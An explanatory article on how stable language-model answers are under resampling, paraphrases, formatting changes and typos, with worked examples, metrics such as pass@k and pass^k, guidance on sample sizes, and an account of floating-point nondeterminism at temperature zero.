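# How stable language model answers are under small input changes, and when resampling stops being worth it

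## What stable answers are and what resampling does

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Someone types in a question (the prompt) and the model returns an answer. Asking the same question again can produce a different answer, and so can rewording it, changing its layout or making a typing mistake. Stability is the degree to which a model's answers stay the same across these repeats and changes, whether or not the answers are correct.

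People who chat with a model can usually tolerate some instability, but an insurer that uses one to sort claims needs the same claim to be sorted the same way each time. One remedy is resampling, which means querying the model several times on the same task and then combining or filtering the answers. The other is to pay for a more reliable model and query it once.

### How a model draws an answer

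Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how a model generates an answer. The model uses the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts over on the longer text. An early pick therefore affects everything the model computes afterwards.

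Most decoders pick by a random draw, weighted by the probabilities. Temperature is the setting that controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A high $T$ flattens the distribution and gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. A low $T$ piles the probability onto the top-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, and raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

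| Action | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

At temperature 1, two runs of this system on the same customer's request would take different actions 53% of the time (one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities). At temperature 0.5, that falls to about a quarter.

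NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a how-to page from New York University, has a more colourful case. It asks a model to finish the sentence "The sun is shining and the sky is". At a temperature of 0.1 the only likely answer is blue. At 2.0 blue is still common, but the sky may also be "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse". (The example also instructs the model not to be a helpful assistant, which may account for some of the chartreuse.)

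Setting the temperature to zero usually makes the decoder take the most likely token every time, though it does not guarantee identical outputs. Many buyers can no longer choose this setting and have to accept some randomness. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, along with top-k and top-p, two settings that discard unlikely tokens before sampling. A table compiled by users in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows much the same for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. GPT-5.2 is an exception because it accepts a temperature when the caller switches its reasoning off.

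### One question asked three ways

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the question "What is the capital of Scotland?", which is simple enough to follow through several cases. Current models answer it correctly, so the example here assumes a weak model with made-up probabilities.

Suppose that when asked "What is the capital of Scotland?", a model answers Edinburgh with probability 0.9 and Glasgow with probability 0.1. Two runs will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Differences between answers when exactly the same prompt is run again are called sampling noise. If one run returns "It is Edinburgh" and the other "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", only the wording differs, which doesn't matter to most buyers. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that an analyst has to decide what counts as the same answer before measuring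 anything, including whether to accept the spelling "Edinborough".

We can also reformat the prompt by putting the question in capitals, writing "QUESTION:" in front of it and adding a blank line after it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats formatting choices (separators, casing, spacing) separately from paraphrases because they don't change the words. In this hypothetical example, the model answers Edinburgh with probability 0.8 when given the reformatted prompt.

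Last, paraphrasing the question as "Which city serves as the capital of Scotland?" might lower the probability of Edinburgh to 0.4, leaving 0.6 for Glasgow. The modal answer, the one the model gives most often to a particular prompt, would then switch from the right city to the wrong one.

The paraphrase and the new format are both small input variations, which are changes to the prompt that keep its meaning and are not designed to attack the model. Typos and reordered multiple-choice options also count. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a similar definition, covering changes of wording, template or spelling that leave the meaning intact. The wording effect is the difference in the distribution of answers between two prompts that mean the same, including prompts that differ only in formatting. In the Scottish example, it is the gap between 0.9 and 0.8, or between 0.9 and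 0.4.

One answer per prompt is not enough to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. If the original prompt returns Edinburgh and the paraphrase returns Glasgow, the paraphrase may have caused the change. But the same pair would appear 9% of the time if both prompts returned Edinburgh with probability 0.9 and Glasgow with probability 0.1. Herbold and Lemmerich therefore ask analysts to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they vary.

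*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each in its original wording and in several paraphrases. It used deterministic decoding so that random sampling could not cause differences between answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, one of the models, Qwen-3 1.7B, got 16.9% of the questions right in their original wording. It also scored 16.9% when each question was given its most common grade across the wordings (correct, incorrect or not attempted). The two grades differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the overall score.

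Some of the paraphrases may not have meant the same thing as the originals. The researchers had people check about 1,250 pairs, and they agreed with the automatic filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test. A few paraphrases could therefore be bad, but not 23%. The overall pattern also held when the researchers tried a stricter filter on a set of school mathematics problems.

The distinction matters for resampling because rerunning a prompt only draws from that prompt's distribution. A thousand runs of "Which city serves as the capital of Scotland?" would measure precisely how strongly this model favours Glasgow under that wording, but would not reveal that a different phrasing leads to Edinburgh.

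Deliberate attacks are a separate subject, because an attacker searches for the worst possible input, while ordinary users write whatever comes naturally. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also leave attacks out when they measure the reliability of agents, which are models that plan and act through software tools. Their example of a harmless rewording is a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Both requests should get the same service.

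### Stable answers can be wrong

Stability and correctness are different properties, and a model can have either without the other. Here are four imaginary models, each with ten runs of the same Scottish prompt:

| | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Edinburgh 10 times | Glasgow 10 times |
| **Unstable** | Edinburgh 7 times, Glasgow 3 | Edinburgh 3 times, Glasgow 7 |

To somebody who doesn't know the answer, the two stable models look equally dependable, and the one that always returns Glasgow looks much more dependable than the one that returns Edinburgh seven times in ten.

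This also happens with real models, on questions that matter more. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 200 medical exam questions in five prompt styles. Gemma 2 picked the same wrong option in all five styles on 77 questions (38.5%), which the paper calls "reliable incorrectness". A doctor who checked one of those answers by rephrasing the question in another of the five styles would have seen the same wrong answer and been falsely reassured.

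Stability does carry some information about whether an answer is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 agent runs, and agents that took similar steps each time were generally right more often than agents whose steps varied. The pattern reversed on hard questions, defined as those on which the models averaged under 40%. Of the 61 cases in which an agent behaved consistently on these questions, 52 were marked wrong. Roughly 30% of the 52 were grading mistakes, where the agent had given a correct answer in an unexpected form, which leaves about 36 real failures. Many wrong answers were to be expected, since the group was defined by low scores. Still, agreement between runs offers little reassurance on hard questions, where a user would most want it.

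### Three ways to use several answers

Voting, which researchers also call self-consistency, is the simplest form of resampling. The user runs the prompt several times and keeps the most frequent answer. For example, a company that sorts incoming email into complaints, refund requests and general questions might ask for the label five times and use the most frequent one. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits labels, numbers and short facts, but helps little with essays. The program may first convert answers to a standard format, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as the same answer.

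Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. There is some reason to hope for this, since a question often has one right answer and many wrong ones. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) plots 30 answers to each of four questions, and the correct answers tend to bunch together while the incorrect ones tend to spread out. Four questions are too few to establish a general pattern, and Gemma 2's 77 questions show that wrong answers can bunch together too. In the table above, a vote over the ten runs produces a stable, correct answer from the model that leans towards Edinburgh and a stable, wrong answer from the model that leans towards Glasgow.

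Retrying means running the prompt and testing the answer, then repeating until an answer passes. This requires a checker, usually called a "verifier" in the literature, which is any test that accepts or rejects an answer. Programmers routinely use unit tests for this. A coding assistant writes a function and tries again if the project's tests fail. The checker can also be a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs line by line) or a human reviewer.

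With a good checker, resampling can find the right answer even if it isn't the most common one, as long as it turns up in some of the runs. For example, the paraphrased prompt leads to Edinburgh with probability 0.4. A vote over many runs will almost always return Glasgow, but someone who checks each answer against an atlas will need an average of two and a half tries to reach Edinburgh.

The outcome then depends on what the checker tests. Hydari and Iqbal list schema validation, which tests whether an output has the required format, among the ordinary components of agents. This check catches garbled output, but it also passes a correctly formatted record containing the wrong answer "Glasgow", an error called a false acceptance.

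Some tasks have no single right answer to vote on and no clear pass-or-fail test. For these, the user can collect several candidates, score each one and keep the best, a method called reranking or best-of-n. A shop that wants a product description might ask for eight drafts and have an editor or a second model mark them out of ten. The method needs a scorer whose marks reflect what the user cares about. It also returns a draft even when all eight are bad, whereas a checker would reject them all.

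All of these methods assume that unused attempts do no harm. Discarding seven drafts costs a little money, but an agent that issues a refund on every attempt would issue several refunds, so in that case the resampling has to happen before any action takes effect.

### More calls or a better model

Extra calls cost money that could go towards a better model. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, against $4 and $20 for the less capable Claude Opus 5.5. If both models use the same number of tokens, two calls to Opus cost as much as one call to Fable, and a vote over three Opus answers costs 50% more than one Fable call. The token counts will differ, partly because Fable by default runs at a higher effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, but the prices are close enough that both options are worth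 considering.

The better purchase depends on why the answers vary. If a buyer's prompts mostly lead to the right answer and sampling noise causes occasional errors, a few more calls and a vote may be enough. If customers' phrasing makes the wrong answer the most common one, voting over more runs of the same prompt only returns that wrong answer more consistently, so the buyer needs a checker, a different prompt or a different model.

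## How to measure stability

To measure stability, the tester chooses tasks, writes variants of each prompt, checks that the variants keep the meaning, runs each variant several times, scores the answers and summarises the scores. A mistake at any step can be mistaken for instability in the model.

The tasks themselves may contain mistakes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An ambiguous task can make a model look unstable when it is alternating between two reasonable readings.

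The variants should resemble what users write. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Meta, uses word-level damage (typos, stray spaces), padding around the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. Its default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make. Scores on such prompts are closer to a stress test than to an estimate of what ordinary users will experience.

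### Variants that change the task

A paraphrase can easily change the meaning of a question slightly. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can stand in for survey respondents, partly by comparing their answers to original and paraphrased questions. A list of exclusions, fixed before there were any model results, removed 19 of the 108 pairs from the main score. The excluded paraphrases made changes such as replacing "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary". Somebody can think that a government should do something without thinking it necessary. If those pairs had been kept, a model could have looked unstable on up to 18% of the pairs because it responded to real differences in meaning.

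Romanou and colleagues report a much lower failure rate. They count a variant as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions with typos, deleted function words, or merged or split words, and found five failures (0.2%). Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. The failures involved words that a question's logic depends on, such as "greater than".

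The gap between 0.2% and 18% arises partly because only exam questions have an answer key. The right option on an exam often stays right when the wording becomes a little broader, whereas any change in the scope of a survey question may legitimately change the answer.

Automatic similarity checks are a weaker safeguard. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced medical terms with synonyms, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to pick the closest candidates. One listed substitution replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument for doing it. The two words appear in the same sentences, which probably explains their high similarity, but they aren't interchangeable.

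*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, checks its pairs of instructions more carefully. A program confirms that both instructions in a pair specify the same set of answers, that neither inverts the question, that each uses the vocabulary of its own task and that the two are not near-duplicates. As *JudgeSense* points out, these checks don't prove that the two instructions call for the same judgement, so a person still has to read them. Because the benchmark varies only the instructions and not the material to be graded, that person has twenty templates to compare instead of thousands of questions.

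A few faulty variants can distort a stability measurement. In *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but only 6.7% when the descriptions contradicted themselves. A model can't be expected to write the same program from a contradictory description, so this drop doesn't measure stability. But if 5% of a tester's variants were that bad, they would lower average accuracy by over 3 percentage points, more than most of the models in *Brittlebench* lost to paraphrasing.

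### Running each prompt more than once

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their estimate of how much the wording matters includes any sampling noise and is an upper limit, as they acknowledge. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times in its original wording and also wrote five paraphrases of it, so the two kinds of variation can be examined separately.

*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends a similar control for anyone studying a specific prompt change, such as altering a patient's gender in a medical question. The tester also measures how much the answers change under paraphrases that alter about as many tokens, and how much they change across repeated runs of the same prompt.

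### How scoring can create instability

Many tests use a shortcut to score answers. With rigid answer matching, a program searches the output for a pattern such as "Answer: B" and marks everything else wrong, including "the second option is correct". With log-likelihood scoring, the program looks up the probability that the model assigns to each listed option and treats the highest as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. A new layout can shift those probabilities even if the model would have given the same answer in its own words.

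Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that these shortcuts create much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models (four small open ones, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote 12 templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer. The models always took their most likely token, which removes most sampling noise. The researchers scored the answers twice where they could, once with the usual automatic rules and once with a judge, a second model that decides whether each answer means the same as the correct one.

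On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, log-likelihood scoring gave Google's Gemma 2 an accuracy between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

The model rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each row compares the two scoring methods on the same models. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

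| Benchmark | Rank correlation, automatic rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same human grade under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
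| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The MATH row supports the argument. Its automatic rules convert expressions to a standard form before comparing them, and they are good enough that the judge made no difference. The choice of judge also mattered little, since GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that templates barely matter. At least one template changed whether the answer was right on 27% of questions overall and on almost half of those in GPQA Diamond. People graded the answers, so rigid matching can't explain these changes. Average accuracy can hide them, as it did with the paraphrases of Faghih and colleagues.

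*Brittlebench* gives some support to both sides. The models it tested could reason freely before putting a letter inside an answer tag, which a program then read. The worst of three paraphrasing styles lowered average scores across six multiple-choice tests by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, which fits the argument of Hua and colleagues, but by 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The worst kind of word-level damage lowered the two models' scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively.

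Some of the larger drops in *Brittlebench* look like scoring failures. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when prompts included worked examples and had quotation marks added around them. Guessing would have scored roughly 20 to 25%, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in many of the outputs.

Running the code avoids the matching problem, since a correct program passes its tests however the model writes it. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy on HumanEval almost collapsed under word-level damage because the models copied the damage into their programs, producing broken lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. However, a HumanEval prompt includes the opening lines of the program the model must complete, so splitting words there may damage the code as well as the description.

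Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, also compare how programs behave. They generate many rewordings of a task, sort them by distance from the original and test them in that order until the resulting program behaves differently. They measure robustness as the distance to this first failure. Four older models, including Codex and Llama 2, were less robust to rewording on complex tasks and advanced topics such as multi-threading. The algorithm calls the model only once per rewording, so a chance failure could end the search early.

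Evidence from tests scored by meaning is more limited. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to score SimpleQA answers and still found that accuracy varied between prompt versions. But it drew a new set of 1,000 questions for each version, so some of the variation came from the questions.

Rigid scoring therefore explains much of the change in average scores and rankings, especially for small models under log-likelihood scoring. It doesn't explain why people graded answers differently across templates, or why some programs fail to run.

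Comparing text is a mistake when only the result matters. *Code Roulette* (2025) measures how similar a model's programs are before and after the prompt changes. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms pushed similarity just below 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Two programs can share little text and both be correct, so the score measures variety at least as much as unreliability.

LLM judges can be unstable too. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes testing them with typos, line breaks and synonyms before trusting their scores. The judges in *Flaw or Artifact?* were given the correct answer, which made their task easier than rating an essay.

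### Metrics for comparing prompts

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two answers match. If one prompt returns answer $a$ with probability $P(a)$ and another returns it with probability $Q(a)$, then

$$\text{Agreement} = \sum_a P(a)\,Q(a)$$

For two runs of the same prompt, $Q$ equals $P$. In the Scottish example, two runs of the original question agree 82% of the time, while the original and the paraphrase agree 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). The tester needs the first figure to interpret the second. Agreement doesn't measure correctness, so a model that always answers Glasgow scores 100%. It also depends on the number of options, since random guessing gives 50% agreement on yes-or-no questions and 25% with four choices. Hua and colleagues therefore also report Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

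The best-to-worst spread compares accuracy under the most and least favourable prompts:

$$\text{Spread} = \max_j \text{Acc}_j - \min_j \text{Acc}_j$$

where $\text{Acc}_j$ is accuracy under prompt $j$. This is easy to grasp, but it tends to grow with every prompt added, and sampling noise inflates it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on each of 100 questions under all of 12 prompts, so that wording has no effect whatsoever. With one run per question, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, and the expected spread is about 13 points. The standard deviation across prompts doesn't grow with the number of prompts in this way, though noise inflates it as well.

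Worst-prompt accuracy is the lower end of that spread, $\min_j \text{Acc}_j$. It suits a company that will use one template for everything and worries about having picked a bad one. A stricter version takes the worst wording separately for each task, which suits a service whose users write their own prompts. ReCode, a benchmark for programming models described in a chapter of *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), includes such a metric, robust pass@k. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), which studies a C-to-Rust translation system, uses the same metric and describes it as worst-case performance over $s$ randomly altered prompts. The result is hard to interpret without $s$, because a model with a 95% chance of success on every wording has only a 60% chance of succeeding on all of them when there are ten.

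Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to paraphrasing with a ratio:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

Here $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy on the original prompts and $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ is accuracy on the paraphrases. The cap at 1 hides improvements. In *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.5% on the original questions and 46.7% on freely written paraphrases, which would count as perfect robustness. A model whose gains and losses cancel out would also count as perfectly robust. The original wording is also an arbitrary reference point, since it is just the version the test's creators happened to write. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, instead reports, for each question, the gap between the score on the original phrasing and the average score over many natural phrasings. A positive gap means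 the original wording was more favourable than average.

### Metrics for repeated runs

Outcome consistency, also from Rabanser and colleagues, measures whether a model succeeds or fails on the same tasks each time. If $p_t$ is the probability of success on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks,

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

The formula comes from the variance of a single success-or-failure outcome, $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because a model that fails every task also gets a perfect score, accuracy has to be reported alongside stability.

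Two further metrics depend on how many attempts the user makes. Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. All-k success, or pass^k, is the probability that all $k$ runs are correct. Yao and colleagues proposed the second because a customer-service agent has to get the same request right every time, whereas a programmer with good tests needs only one working solution. Averaged over tasks,

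$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t^{\,k}$$

The true success rate $p_t$ is never known exactly, and using the measured rate in these formulas gives biased results. Suppose the true rate on a task is 80%. The chance of five successes in a row is then 33%, but a tester who runs the task five times and raises the measured rate to the fifth power will get 48% on average. This happens because an overestimate of the rate raises its fifth power by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that using the measured rate underestimates pass@k instead.

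The usual remedy is to count combinations. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the unbiased estimates for that task are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. With eight successes in ten runs, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%.

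These estimators need at least $k$ runs per task, and the one for pass^k is zero for any task with fewer than $k$ successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, reports the biased version for that reason. This choice is questionable because the biased version overstates the agents' reliability. The average of the unbiased estimates over the 507 tasks would still have been unbiased, since overestimates on some tasks offset the zeros on others.

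The formulas also assume independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of unit tests as $n$, since a program run on 100 tests is still one attempt.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose model A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Both average 80%, so a standard accuracy score would not distinguish them.

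| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| pass^8 | 17% | 51% |
| pass@2 | 96% | 92% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For model A, pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%. For model B, it is the average of 1 and 0.6⁸ (about 0.02), or 51%. A company that handles the same kinds of requests all day would prefer B, because B never fails on half of the tasks. A programmer who can test each answer but can make only two tries would prefer A.

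Plugging measured rates into the formula adds $4p(1-p)/K$ to each task's score, where $K$ is the number of runs per task. Five runs per task would therefore overstate both consistency scores, giving 0.49 for A and 0.62 for B on average. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are not comparable without a correction.

Real agents can look more like B. In the 2024 τ-bench results, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time. (Another language model plays the customer in τ-bench and words its messages afresh in each trial, so these repeats contain more than the agent's own sampling noise.)

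### How many prompts and runs are enough

*ReliableEval* offers a procedure for choosing the number of prompts. The tester first sets an acceptable error $\epsilon$ and an acceptable risk $\delta$ of exceeding it. The evaluation counts as reliable if $n$ randomly chosen prompt versions satisfy

$$\Pr\left(|\hat\mu_n-\mu|>\epsilon\right)<\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean accuracy over all versions that keep the meaning and $\hat\mu_n$ is the mean over the sample. The variance has to meet the same condition. Lior and colleagues suggest an error of 1 percentage point and a risk of 10%.

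The tester then defines the permitted variations, such as instruction wording, option order and separators. Running every version is impossible, so the tester runs a large number of them, 100 in this case, on a reference model and uses the mean result as an estimate of the true mean. The tester then draws many subsets of each size and finds the smallest size at which deviations from that estimate stay within the margin. Testing each of the other models takes only that many prompts.

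Lior and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on three benchmarks. The number of prompts required depended on both the model and the benchmark. Different models' scores often overlapped across prompts, so someone could pick a prompt to suit a preferred ranking, although the models' average scores may still differ. The small Llama 3.1 8B needed more prompts than the 70B version, so a cheap model can provide a safe upper limit on the number needed. This can save money, because the reference runs cost $420 on Llama 3.3 70B and $60 to $100 on each of the other four models.

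The method has two weak points. The subsets come from the same 100 versions that define the "true" mean, so the error shrinks to zero at 100 whether or not 100 is enough. The 1-point margin (0.01) is strict for the mean but very loose for the variance, because a model whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across prompts has a variance of only 0.0025.

The number of prompts needed for a margin of error $\epsilon$ is roughly $(1.64\,\sigma/\epsilon)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts. For a 1-point margin, this is 11 prompts if $\sigma$ is 2 points and 68 if it is 5. Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge would need about 2,100 prompts under log-likelihood scoring but only one under the judge, so it is better to fix the scoring before adding more runs.

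The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to know. For a single task with a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is 18 points after 5 runs, 9 after 20 and 4 after 100. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times. Estimating an average over many tasks takes far fewer runs per task. Running 500 such tasks five times each would estimate average accuracy on those tasks with a standard error of 0.8 points.

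*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends repeating runs until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the money runs out, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. This saves runs on easy cases, but it needs a sensible minimum. A model with an 80% success rate will succeed five times in a row about a third of the time, and a simple standard error calculated from those five runs would be zero.

A statistical model can predict pass^k for values of $k$ larger than the number of runs. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) do this by fitting a smooth distribution to the success rates of all the tasks together. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded runs per task. When they estimated pass^60 from 10 runs, the average error was 4.9 points, compared with 12 points when they used the measured rates directly. They recommend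 the combination formulas instead when there are at least $k$ runs per task. The predictions are still uncertain on small tests, and with 30 tasks and five runs each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

The same method can estimate how accuracy varies across prompts without running every prompt on every question. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it used 300 prompt–question pairs to estimate the distribution of scores with an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for a similar existing method.

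Picking the best prompt from a small test is riskier. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation conditions changed, especially on small budgets. It suggests subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each prompt's score before choosing the highest, so that a prompt is less likely to win because of a few lucky runs.

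## Why small changes alter answers, and by how much

Two answers to the same question often match word for word up to a certain token, then differ. At that token, two candidates have almost equal scores, so a tiny shift in those scores can change which one the model picks.

### How a near-tie becomes a different answer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether a jacket can go back after 32 days, and the shop accepts returns for "about a month". The model gives the opening word "Unfortunately" a probability of 0.51 and "Yes" a probability of 0.49. With only two candidates and a temperature of 1, these probabilities depend only on the gap between the raw scores:

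$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

A split of 51 to 49 corresponds to a gap of 0.04. If the customer's leaving out a comma lowers the gap by 0.1, the probability of "Unfortunately" falls to 0.485, and a decoder that always takes the most likely token will start with "Yes" instead. The model computes the rest of the reply from text that already contains that word, so it goes on to explain how to return the jacket instead of why it's too late.

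The same shift would barely affect a confident choice. At a probability of 0.99, the gap is 4.6, and lowering the gap by 0.1 reduces the probability to 0.989. In general, a small change $\delta$ in the gap changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is largest when $p$ is one half and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying sets of other requests, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Raw scores moved by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. The effect was about the same size on three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei, and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270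 million to 12 billion parameters.

With random sampling, the missing comma only lowers the chance of "Unfortunately" from 51% to 48.5%, and two runs of the original question would already have disagreed about half the time. A near-tie therefore shows up as sampling noise at higher temperatures and as a sudden change of answer at temperature zero.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of the same prompt on different hardware set-ups. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%.

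### Why identical prompts can differ at temperature zero

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Many models run in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and they add up long lists of numbers for every token.

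The order changes because servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. In a large batch, each core of the graphics chip can work through whole sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts at the end, which changes the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues against the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result each time. The server also returns exactly the same answers when given exactly the same set of requests, but the results look random to a single user, who can't see or control the other requests.

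Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. When the engineers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

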